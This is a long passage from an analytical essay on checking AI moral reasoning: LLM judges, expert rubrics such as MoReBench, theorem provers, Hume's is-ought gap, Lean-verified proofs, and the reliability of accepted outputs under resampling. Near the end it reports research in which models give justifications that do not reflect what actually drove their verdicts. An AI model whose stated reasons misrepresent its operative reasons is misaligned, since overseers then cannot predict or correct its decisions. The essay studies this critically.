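The reward measures how confident the judge is, so a confident mistake by the judge can still earn the full reward. Wang and colleagues are more cautious about safety, where the judge assesses each answer on ten aspects of safety, such as fraud and self-harm. An answer passes only if it scores above the upper threshold on most of them and below the lower threshold on none, whereas a moral answer has to pass only one test.

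The paper is also inconsistent about which model is the judge. In the main text, it is a frozen copy of the language model Qwen-2.5-14B, but in the appendix, it is the model being trained. This matters because the judge's standard can change during training unless the judge is frozen.

### Comparing two arguments

Asking which of two arguments is better requires no thresholds. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) uses this method for arguments about dilemmas from classic novels. The judge, a version of Google's Gemma-4, considers 15 aspects of argument quality. It then picks the better argument in logic, in rhetoric, in dialectic (roughly, how well it contributes to settling the disagreement) and overall, but only the overall preference counts.

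Language models often favour an argument because of its position in the prompt, so the system gives the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the system records a tie.

To find out whether the judge's preferences match people's, the researchers tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. They compared a small version of Gemma-4 with a version of about 31 billion parameters. For every 100 pairs, their figures imply these results:

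| Outcome | Small judge | Large judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the argument people rated higher | 52.2 | 71.8 |
| Chose the other argument | 14.3 | 17.5 |
| Reached no decision | 33.5 | 10.7 |

The two judges were about equally accurate when they reached a decision (78.5% and 80.4%). The large judge made slightly more wrong choices in total because it left far fewer pairs undecided. The small judge might therefore be safer in a system that refers undecided cases to a person, though it would refer three times as many.

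Accuracy depended heavily on how clear the human preference was. The large judge agreed with people on 95.0% of the decided pairs where one argument had a much higher rating, but on only 57.1% where the ratings were close. Another group of crowdworkers might also have ranked the close pairs differently, so the low figure isn't necessarily a failure.

A bigger limitation is that the ratings measure how good an argument seems to ordinary readers. The small judge's overall preference most often matched its preference on rhetoric, while the large judge's most often matched its preference on logic. A small judge may therefore prefer an eloquent argument for a bad conclusion. Comparison also doesn't show whether either argument is good enough to act on, because the judge will pick a winner even if both doctors argue that no patient with a fever can ever refuse treatment.

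### How MoReBench scores an argument

A rubric can set an absolute standard. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas in which an AI either advises a person or has to act itself. The rubrics came from 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had a doctorate in a relevant field or in law. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and the final set has 23,018 criteria.

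The writers gave each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), leaving out 0. A judge model then receives the response and one criterion at a time, and answers yes or no to whether the response meets it. A response earns a criterion's weight by meeting it if the weight is positive, or by not meeting it if the weight is negative. Chiu and colleagues describe a score from 0 to 100, which amounts to

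$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{earned}} |p_j|}{\sum_{j} |p_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$.

In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must choose between reaching the summit for medical research and turning back because a climber shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria, whose absolute weights add up to 51. A response that meets every requirement except mentioning the lost medical knowledge (3 points), the grant funding (2) and the researchers' reputations (2) scores 44 out of 51, or 86%. An empty response scores 12% because it avoids both errors listed in the rubric.

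One of these errors, weighted −3, is claiming that either option is "universally the correct option". Chiu and colleagues asked for rubrics that don't depend on a particular moral theory, but this criterion isn't neutral. Someone who believes you should never risk a colleague's life for research would lose points for saying so.

### How reliable the judge is

Chiu and colleagues tested possible judges on 7,176 pairs of responses and criteria, each of which human experts had marked "met" or "not met". They used an F1 score that weighted the two labels equally, and reported each judge's lowest score across several categories of response. GPT-5 scored 77.5 and the open model GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3. They chose GPT-oss-120b because GPT-5 cost about 80 times as much to run.

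A judge with these scores can still make a fair number of mistakes. Random mistakes partly cancel out over 20 or more criteria, but systematic ones don't. If the judge often misses points that a response makes indirectly, every response written in that style will score too low.

Results from other professional fields are mixed. In *PRBench* (2025), which uses expert rubrics for high-stakes professional reasoning, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.60 for both models and 0.59 for the experts.

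*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports a much worse result from a Polish legal examination. GPT-4o received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but still scored the legal substance of AI-written answers far higher than the human examiners did. Its scores were close to theirs only for style and language.

GPT-4o is an old model, but the difference may also come from the task. The judge in *PRBench* decides whether a response contains a specific point, while the judge of the legal exam rated the quality of a whole analysis. Judging a moral argument involves both tasks. Checking whether an argument mentions the patient's confusion is easier than judging whether it gives the confusion the right importance.

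### What the models scored

Chiu and colleagues scored the "thinking traces" that 14 models from 2025 generated before answering. The table shows each type of criterion's share of the rubric and the proportion of those criteria that the models satisfied.

| What the criteria test | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% | 69.1% |
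| Reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 24.2% | 47.9% | 65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 16.1% | 50.1% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% | 85.5% |

The models did worst at weighing considerations against each other, which is arguably the core of moral reasoning. Their higher score for avoiding harm may be less impressive than it looks, because both harm criteria in the expedition rubric describe things to avoid, and a response can satisfy them without any moral reasoning.

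The ranking of models is harder to trust. Companies such as OpenAI and Google usually publish only summaries of their models' thinking, and a summary can leave out points that the model considered. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 26.9% of the criteria on weighing considerations. The trace in one published example is mostly remarks about planning an answer and contains little of the answer's content. When other researchers later used the same rubrics to score open-ended responses from 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first.

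Length also affects the scores. In three of the five model families with several sizes, the smallest model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write longer traces, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When the researchers corrected the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

### Zhu and Lazar's challenge

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores reflect the test more than the models. They point out that the philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain, whereas the models wrote an analysis, and a good analysis doesn't need to mention everything.

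Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. A judge model then decided whether each human criterion made the same underlying point as something in the model's rubric.

| Model | Human criteria captured by its rubric | Score of its own analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
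| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Both columns weight the criteria by importance. The frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human rubrics, which suggests they can identify most of what the philosophers considered relevant.

But the two Llama models are tiny by current standards, and one of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. Another explanation is that the test is too easy, because a long list of broad criteria will contain something similar to almost any point. Their comparison by text similarity, which covered all 500 public dilemmas, found no close match in the models' rubrics for 46.5% of the human concepts, though that method can miss the same idea in different words. A useful control would be to compare each human rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If the judge still found many matches, the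 figures above would be much weaker evidence of moral knowledge.

### Rewriting the human rubrics

Zhu and Lazar's second argument is about how the criteria were worded. Chiu and colleagues had told their experts that a criterion should apply to most good responses, not to just one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human criteria for the public dilemmas against this rule and rewrite those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%.

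In one dilemma, someone is reluctant to take medication their therapist recommends. The original criterion required a response to explain that refusing "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward". The new version requires it to describe the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. The original seems too narrow, since a good response could easily leave out the therapist's uncertainty.

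After some of the criteria were rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Almost all of the gain came from the rewritten criteria. In a detailed check of five models, the larger ones rose from 58.5% to 96.3% on those criteria and stayed at about 87% on the rest.

Rewriting the rubrics raised the score even though the models' responses stayed the same, so the gain reflects how heavily the score depends on the wording of the criteria, not better moral reasoning. The evidence is mixed on whether the rewritten rubrics are better, and therefore on whether the old ones were faulty.

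Some human-written criteria seem to add requirements that have little to do with moral reasoning, which supports Zhu and Lazar's view. They compared 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria that made the same or nearly the same point. The models' responses met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model-written version 89.4%. In a dilemma about taking a German shepherd to college, the human criterion required a response that "honestly assesses" whether a dormitory is a "suitable and humane environment" for the dog. The model's criterion required the response to consider the dog's welfare and whether the dormitory is suitable. The judge failed one response on the human criterion but passed it on the model's.

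However, the rewriting may have gone too far. Chiu and colleagues also told their experts to make each criterion "highly specific to the moral case". GPT-5.4's prompt included the rule about generality but omitted this one, which probably encouraged the model to flag criteria that were properly specific. Some rewrites also broke the rule that a criterion should test only one thing. For example, one new criterion requires both the significance of the therapist's advice and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

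The new rubrics also distinguish less well between models. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 11.7 to 7.6 points, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two may reason equally well about ethics, but these scores are weak evidence of that because almost every model passes the test.

The 44% figure also depends on the choice of judge. Zhu and Lazar had three models check the human-written criteria from 100 dilemmas. GPT-5.4 failed 47.9% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.4% and Kimi K2.5 29.9%. All three models failed the same 23.8% of the human-written criteria, compared with 5.8% of the model-written ones. This supports the claim that the human rubrics break the rule more often, but the true rate could be well below 44%.

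Models did all of this checking. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the 13 models whose scores rose, and models tend to favour their own output. If models share an idea of what a general criterion looks like, agreement among three of them doesn't show that philosophers would accept it. Moral philosophers would best settle this by comparing the old and new criteria without knowing which were which.

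### How well experts do

Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that, without a human comparison on the analysis task, a score of about 60% could be below, at or above human level. Chiu and colleagues collected some relevant evidence by asking experts to write essays of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas, at low, medium and high quality. The rubrics separated the three levels. Two groups of experts also wrote high-quality essays for opposite conclusions. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance, so there was no sign that the rubrics favoured one side.

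It isn't clear what the experts' score of 0.53 means. Chiu and colleagues describe a scale that starts at zero, on which the experts would have earned 53% of the available points. But the formula they print runs from −1 to 1, and on that scale 0.53 corresponds to about 77%. The models in Zhu and Lazar's study scored between 63% and 75% on the original rubrics, so the experts did worse than the models on the first scale and slightly better on the second. The essays were also short and covered few cases, so even a clear figure would be only a rough guide.

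The higher scores would be much more convincing if the rewritten rubrics still separated the low-quality essays from the high-quality ones.

### Is checking easier than proposing?

A proposer-checker system makes most sense when checking is easier than proposing. It usually is in mathematics, where finding a proof can take years but a computer can check a formal proof in minutes. Checking is less obviously easier in ethics, because a judge of moral arguments needs much the same understanding as someone who writes them.

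Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, tested both abilities with AMAeval, a benchmark that divides a moral argument into two steps. The first derives a specific rule from a general value, and the second determines whether an action follows it. In one example, a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants assisted suicide. The first step goes from the value of sanctity to the rule "uphold the sanctity of life", and the second concludes that helping the patient to die would break this rule.

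In the evaluating half of the test, models judged arguments written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the researchers compared their answers with human labels. In the building half, the models wrote the steps themselves, and a classifier trained on the human labels marked them as good or bad. The researchers tested 18 open models, with these results for a few of them:

| Model | Evaluating step 1 | Evaluating step 2 | Building step 1 | Building step 2 |
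| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 39.4% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 38.2% | 66.9% | 80.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 27.8% | 69.2% | 47.2% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 26.6% | 49.3% | 40.2% | 25.3% |

Most models scored much higher at building arguments than at evaluating them. This gap doesn't show that they are bad checkers, because the two halves of the test aren't comparable. When evaluating the first step, a model had to choose the right label out of five, while the arguments it built were only graded pass or fail. A model could also build an argument that was easy for it, but it had to evaluate whatever it was given.

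The classifier is also a problem, because on test arguments with human labels it was right only 75% of the time for each step. To pass 98% of a model's output, it must accept nearly all good arguments or nearly all bad ones. Suppose it accepts 98% of good arguments, and that half of the test arguments were good. To be right 75% of the time overall, it would have to accept 48% of the bad ones. With a false acceptance rate that high, a score of 98% doesn't show that nearly all of the model's arguments were sound.

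The benchmark gives better evidence on whether the two abilities are correlated. Models that ranked high at evaluating also tended to rank high at building, with a rank correlation of 0.756. One exception is Phi 4-3.8B, which by the published scores comes fifth out of 18 at building and fifteenth at evaluating, although one passage in the paper describes it as stronger at evaluating. A designer therefore can't assume that the best proposer will also be the best checker. The study left out reasoning models, and much stronger models have appeared since, so its absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems.

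MoReBench suggests that checking becomes easier once the criteria are written down. GPT-oss-120b satisfied only 47.0% of the criteria on weighing considerations in its own thinking, but it was nearly as good as GPT-5 at judging whether other responses met a given criterion. The experts who wrote the criteria had already done the harder work of deciding which considerations mattered and how much. A hospital that wanted to check arguments about feverish patients would have to do the same work before a judge model could help, and revise the rubric whenever a case raised an unlisted consideration.

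## What a passed check does and does not guarantee

Suppose a hospital's system proposes treating the feverish patient who refused, and its checker accepts the proposal. How much the hospital learns from this depends on the checker, because every kind of check relies on assumptions it doesn't test.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What the check takes for granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem prover | The conclusion follows from the premises | The premises are true, the formulas match the sentences, and the logic suits the subject |
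| Constraint solver | No other selection of judgments satisfies the constraints better | The judgments, their weights and the constraints |
| Guard or supervisor | The action, as described, complies with the norms | The norms, the description and the observations |
| Judge model | The judge thought the proposal met the standard | The standard is right and the judge applied it correctly |

The prover, the solver and a rule-based guard guarantee their results if everything in the right-hand column holds. A judge model's pass is only evidence, even if its rubric is perfect. Sigloch and Benzmüller's medical-device system uses both kinds of check. The program compares dates and serial numbers with the source exactly, and scores free text by similarity of meaning. It caught over 83% of fabricated structured details and 72% of fabricated statements. The exact comparison presumably missed some details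 because the program must first find the right items to compare.

A check also covers only what someone thought to specify. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a language model that had to write a function returning the positive numbers in a list. Its function wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers. A larger set of tests exposed the mistake.

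In ethics, nobody has a larger set of tests that would reveal what a check missed. If a hospital's norms forbid only restraint and breaches of privacy, a checker would pass a plan to give a patient a drug and call it a vitamin drip, because no norm covers deception.

### From "is" to "ought"

A prover's dependence on its premises matters more in ethics than in most subjects because of a point David Hume made in 1739. He complained that moral writers begin with claims about what is the case and suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first.

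Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, illustrates the gap with a religious example. "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X" without the further premise that I ought to do whatever God commands, which is a moral principle. Likewise, "the patient is confused and the treatment would save their life" does not entail that you ought to treat them. The underlying idea is that the conclusion of a valid inference contains only what is already in its premises.

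In 1960, the logician Arthur Prior argued that this idea is wrong. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, sets out the argument as a dilemma built on two valid inferences:

1. People in England often drink tea. So either people in England often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
2. People in England do not often drink tea. Either people in England often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

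If the "either-or" sentence is a moral claim, the first inference goes from a fact to a moral conclusion. If it isn't, the second inference does.

Most people suspect a trick here, and Pigden's 1989 paper tries to identify it. In the first inference, you can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the inference is still valid, so the moral words make no difference to its validity. In the second inference they do, so its "either-or" premise is genuinely moral. This reply is awkward for anyone building a moral checker. It works only if "ought" is not part of the logic, so Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. Gerhard Schurz later proved a similar result that allows "ought" to be a logical term.

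In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell gives a different argument, based on the possible-worlds account of obligation. If every fact stays fixed and only the set of morally acceptable worlds changes, "the patient is confused" stays true, but "you ought to treat the patient" can become false. A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion, so the fact doesn't entail the duty.

The proof needs an exception for conclusions that, once the premises are true, stay true however the moral standards change. Prior's first inference falls under this exception because, as long as tea-drinking is common, the "either-or" sentence is true whatever the moral standards are. His second inference isn't a counterexample either, because its premises, taken together, depend on the moral standards.

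The exception also covers some more useful inferences. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, "nobody can save this patient" entails that nobody has a duty to save them, which looks like a moral conclusion from a medical fact. In *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, Vranas (2010) argues from a related principle, that whatever is necessary is obligatory, and concludes that Hume's law is false as usually stated. Russell accepts both inferences as valid in a suitable logic and restricts the law instead. The disagreement matters little for a checker, because treating the feverish patient is neither impossible nor unavoidable, so neither principle can be used to derive a duty from the facts of the case.

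A prover therefore carries the moral content of its premises into its conclusions but can't add any. When an argument lacks a moral premise, the prover correctly fails to complete the proof, and in systems with a repair step, a language model then writes the missing premise. GPT-4o did this in Farjami and colleagues' version of the fever case, when it added that the duty to promote wellbeing "takes precedence". The prover handles such a premise the same way as an added fact about viruses. A sensible precaution would be to flag every added premise that contains an obligation for a person to approve.

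None of this means that moral claims are mere opinion. As Pigden points out, the same kind of proof shows that claims about the past don't entail claims about the future, and nobody concludes that claims about the future can't be true.

### What checked proofs settle in mathematics

A passed check can establish a lot when people agree on the starting points, as they do in mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, in the proof-checking language Lean. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A mathematician who trusts Lean and its axioms doesn't have to follow the proof, but does have to make sure that the statement and the definitions behind it express Fermat's claim. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with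 Lean*, a university lecture, says this match between the formal statement and the intended claim is the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee.

This can go wrong without any error in the proof. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by mathematicians who use Lean, counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code and finds that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

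A check can also cover only part of a set of papers but still include the most important claim. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a certain kind of unusual sphere doesn't exist, so a single example is enough to disprove it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists, while the six papers also say that there are infinitely many.

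*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different objection, that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the proof written in English. If so, Lean's acceptance of the formal proof doesn't show that the English one is correct. But if the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the Lean proof still proves it, even if the English proof argues differently.

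In a moral argument, the reasons matter as well as the verdict. A hospital that overrides a patient's refusal owes the patient its actual reasons, and a formal proof of the same verdict from other reasons would be a poor substitute. People also disagree about the axioms. Two doctors who dispute whether confusion cancels a refusal can both accept that a proof is valid and still disagree about whether to treat.

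### How reliable an accepted proposal is

When a check can make mistakes, the useful question is how often an accepted proposal is good. The calculation in *Learn from What We HAVE* answers this for a checker that is equally accurate on good and bad proposals. To drop that assumption, let $p$ be the share of proposals that are good, $a$ the share of good proposals that the checker accepts, and $f$ the false acceptance rate. Accepted good proposals then make up $pa$ of the total and accepted bad ones $(1-p)f$, so the share of accepted proposals that are good is

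$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

If 60 of 100 proposals are good, a checker with $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$ accepts 54 of them and 8 of the 40 bad ones, so 87% of the accepted proposals are good. If only 20 are good, the same checker accepts 18 of them and 16 of the 80 bad ones, and the figure drops to 53%. A hospital therefore can't judge how far to trust an accepted proposal just from knowing that the checker catches 80% of bad ones.

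When most proposals are bad, reducing false acceptances helps far more than accepting every good proposal. In the second case, raising $a$ from 0.9 to 1 increases the figure from 53% to 56%, while halving $f$ increases it to 69%.

The false acceptance rate also depends on the proposer. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared programs by 17 language models on a set of coding problems. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of the wrong programs by the much stronger GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that a program that passes is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it, because stronger models write far fewer wrong programs. For example, if 2% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's are right, and the tests accept every right one, then 58% of the weak model's accepted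 programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

Something similar probably happens with moral arguments, since a better writer's bad arguments have fewer obvious flaws. A hospital that upgrades its proposer should therefore measure $f$ again. For checkers that give a score, adjusting the pass mark may be enough. Iyengar found that, with 16 of 19 scoring models, a larger Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed mark more often than a smaller one's. When the mark was reset so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 scoring models.

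### Resampling until something passes

A tempting response to a weak proposer is to keep asking until the checker accepts something. Let $s = pa + (1-p)f$ be the chance that any one proposal passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the first pass comes on attempt $k$ is $(1-s)^{k-1}s$, and the chance that it comes then and is good is $(1-s)^{k-1}pa$. Dividing the second by the first gives

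$$\frac{(1-s)^{k-1}\,pa}{(1-s)^{k-1}\,s} = \frac{pa}{s}$$

which is the formula for a single proposal. The number of attempts cancels out. Iyengar proves the same result for systems that generate a fixed number of candidates and pick one of the accepted ones at random.

Resampling does change how often the system releases something. With $p = 0.2$, $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Chance that something passes | Chance of releasing a good verdict | Chance of releasing a bad verdict |
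| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 18% | 16% |
| 5 | 87% | 46% | 41% |
| 10 | 98% | 52% | 46% |

A developer who counts only good verdicts will see a large improvement. Patients will also receive nearly three times as many bad ones.

These figures are for cases of equal difficulty, and the problem is worse when difficulty varies. Suppose half of the cases are easy, with $p = 0.6$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.2$. A verdict that passes on the first attempt is good 75% of the time, but one that passes only on the fifth is good 59% of the time, because most of the easy cases have passed by then, leaving mostly hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical problems. Human experts rechecked the accepted answers and found a larger share wrong when the model had needed more attempts. Judge models underestimated the problem.

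Stroebl and colleagues tested how many attempts are worthwhile. They generated 200 programs per task, used the basic tests as the checker and a more extensive set as the reference standard, and gave a right program a value of 1. When the penalty for releasing a wrong program was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of four models, even though the calculation included no penalty for computing. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero. They also found that many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they tried.

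The models are old and the tasks were all in programming, so the exact numbers won't carry over to ethics. Reliability will still have a ceiling there, because the formula implies one for any checker that sometimes accepts bad proposals.

Having several judge models vote raises a check's maximum reliability only if the models make different mistakes. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

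### What "good" means when people disagree

All of these quantities assume that someone can sort proposals into good and bad. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. In 52 of them (75%), researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with. Only 10 papers (15%) tested whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning that such people could accept it.

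A checker's measured reliability can depend on whose judgment it is compared with. Suppose a checker accepts 62 verdicts about patients who refuse treatment. One panel of doctors agrees with 54 of them, for a reliability of 87%. A second panel gives more weight to refusals and agrees with only 40, for a reliability of 65%. Both figures are correct, and a hospital that publishes either should say whose judgment it used.

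A standard of reasonableness avoids choosing between the panels but makes a pass less informative. If both treating the patient and respecting the refusal are reasonable, the checker should accept either verdict, and the doctor still doesn't know what to do. This standard is most useful for ruling out indefensible verdicts. If a hospital needs one answer, someone with the authority has to choose the standard, and people who disagree should be able to see what it is.

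Consistency is another option, and 28 of the surveyed papers (41%) measured it. Measuring it requires no reference standard, but a system can be perfectly consistent and still act unethically, for example by ignoring every patient's refusal.

### What a rejection shows

A rejection can mislead as much as a pass, especially when the prover ran out of time. In first-order logic, a complete prover will eventually find a proof of any valid argument, but its search may never end if the argument is invalid. No program can always tell in advance which will happen. A prover that stops after 30 seconds has therefore not shown that the argument is invalid, because it might have found a proof with more time.

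Designers can avoid this by using a simpler logic. The input checks in Sigloch and Benzmüller's system only combine a fixed list of conditions, such as whether a serial number or a damage description is on file. They therefore always end with a definite answer, but few moral arguments are simple enough to check this way.

Showing that an argument is invalid requires a counterexample, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One invalid argument is "Any competent patient has the right to refuse. This patient is not competent. So this patient has no right to refuse." A model finder could find a situation with one patient who is not competent and still has the right to refuse, which makes both premises true and the conclusion false. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

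A checker should therefore report whether it found a proof, a counterexample or neither, and not label the last two outcomes "rejected", because they call for different responses. A counterexample shows the proposer that a premise is missing, whereas after a timeout it may be enough to allow more time or split the proof into smaller steps.

Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less of a problem than false acceptances, since a system can generate more candidates until a good one passes. This is true if the system has time for more attempts. In Iyengar's data on software repair, a coding agent that made one attempt fixed 32.5% of the problems. When a judge model had to approve each fix, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent didn't get a second attempt.

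That comparison counts both withheld and wrong answers as failures. Whether this is fair in ethics depends on what happens after a rejection. Little is lost if a doctor then looks at the case, but if nobody treats the feverish patient, a false rejection could be worse than accepting a wrong answer.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

Even a perfect check of a written justification doesn't show what led the model to its verdict. Suppose a model recommends treating the feverish patient because the patient is young, but writes a valid argument about competence. The argument's validity doesn't depend on whether the model relied on it. But the hospital now expects the model to recommend treating an equally confused 80-year-old. The model may instead recommend respecting that patient's refusal, with an equally valid argument from a premise about the values the patient has held throughout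 a long life.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether the reasons given by 13 language models matched their choices. They gave the models six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse, with three kinds of prompt. Judge models then assigned over 600 responses to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

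The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. In most models, the choices broadly matched the stated reasons. In some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, the reasons appealed to high principles while the choices fitted a lower stage better. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that training taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners.

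The mismatch is the most relevant finding for a proposer-checker system, because a checker that read only the justification would miss it. But it is hard to measure with Kohlberg's stages, which classify reasons more than choices. People at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so a judge who assigns a choice to a lower stage has to guess at the reasoning behind it.

The high scores are weaker evidence, because a model that had learned to reason well about principles would also score high, and so might one that only imitated the style. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what developers train models to produce, that no people checked the classifications, and that studying behaviour can't establish the mechanism. They also take the models' similar scores on all six dilemmas as a sign that the models weren't responding to the details, but two answers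 at the same stage can rest on quite different considerations.

The evidence for the general problem is firmer. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave fluent explanations that didn't mention what had determined their answers.

Changing the case is a better test than reading the justification more closely. If the patient's incompetence really is the reason for treatment, the verdict should change when the patient is made lucid but not when the patient is made older. Kasat and colleagues propose something similar, with pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer is wrong. Before relying on the model again, a hospital needs to know whether the stated reason predicts what the model will do. Such tests show this, though they don't reveal the mechanism either.

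### Discovering an argument and justifying it

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, only partly agrees that if an argument's origin doesn't affect its validity, people can use a good moral argument from a machine like any other. Rivelli applies to ethics the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how scientists discover a hypothesis and how they justify it. On this view, language models may help people discover options and arguments, but their output has no weight as justification. Rivelli argues that a model can display an argument, but only a person can assert it, because asserting a reason means taking responsibility for it.

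The proposed procedure therefore starts with a group of experts, who state the moral principle. A language model then drafts several competing proposals for carrying it out, each written as explicit steps. A committee of different people meets without the model. It can choose a proposal, amend one or reject them all, and must record its own argument for the decision. Finally, people monitor the results and must revise the procedure if it doesn't work as expected.

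Rivelli gives three reasons for the restriction. The first is that, because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", a machine trained on data, even on moral texts, cannot become an ethical subject unless people supply a moral starting point. This doesn't follow, because Hume's gap concerns what premises entail, and learning isn't deduction. The same reasoning would imply that no machine could learn to forecast the weather, since past weather doesn't entail future weather.

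The second ground is stronger. Theorems about machine learning show that no method can generalise from data without prior assumptions, and in ethics those assumptions involve values. People's choices must therefore enter somewhere, but perhaps only when they design or train the system, so the theorems don't show that a person must justify each verdict afresh.

The third is that applying a general norm to a particular situation takes judgment that belongs to the people involved. This is plausible for the feverish patient, whose family may know things that aren't in the record, but less plausible for routine cases. Rivelli's own procedure allows a fixed algorithm to handle cases once people have approved the algorithm.

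One argument for relying on checked conclusions is that something can be evidence without asserting anything. Doctors are right to act on a thermometer reading, even though a thermometer can't be held responsible for it. Similarly, if 87% of a system's accepted verdicts are good by a standard the hospital endorses, a doctor has some reason to think an accepted verdict is right. Rivelli's claim that the output carries no independent weight seems too strong here, although the 87% figure depends on a standard that people chose.

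People also accept many conclusions without working through the justification. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman admits to believing results that Lean has verified, and calls this basically an appeal to authority. On a strict view, Friedman doesn't know such a result is true before studying the proof. That is a high standard for knowledge, and a hospital couldn't function if its doctors applied it to every blood test.

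Rivelli is right, however, that a reliable checker can't replace a person who can give the reasons for a decision, defend them and take the blame if they are bad. If the hospital treats a patient against their stated wishes, the patient can ask why, and "the verdict passed our checker" is not an answer. The most defensible position is probably to let a checked verdict influence what a doctor believes, but to require a person to understand and endorse the justification before anyone acts on the verdict in a serious case.

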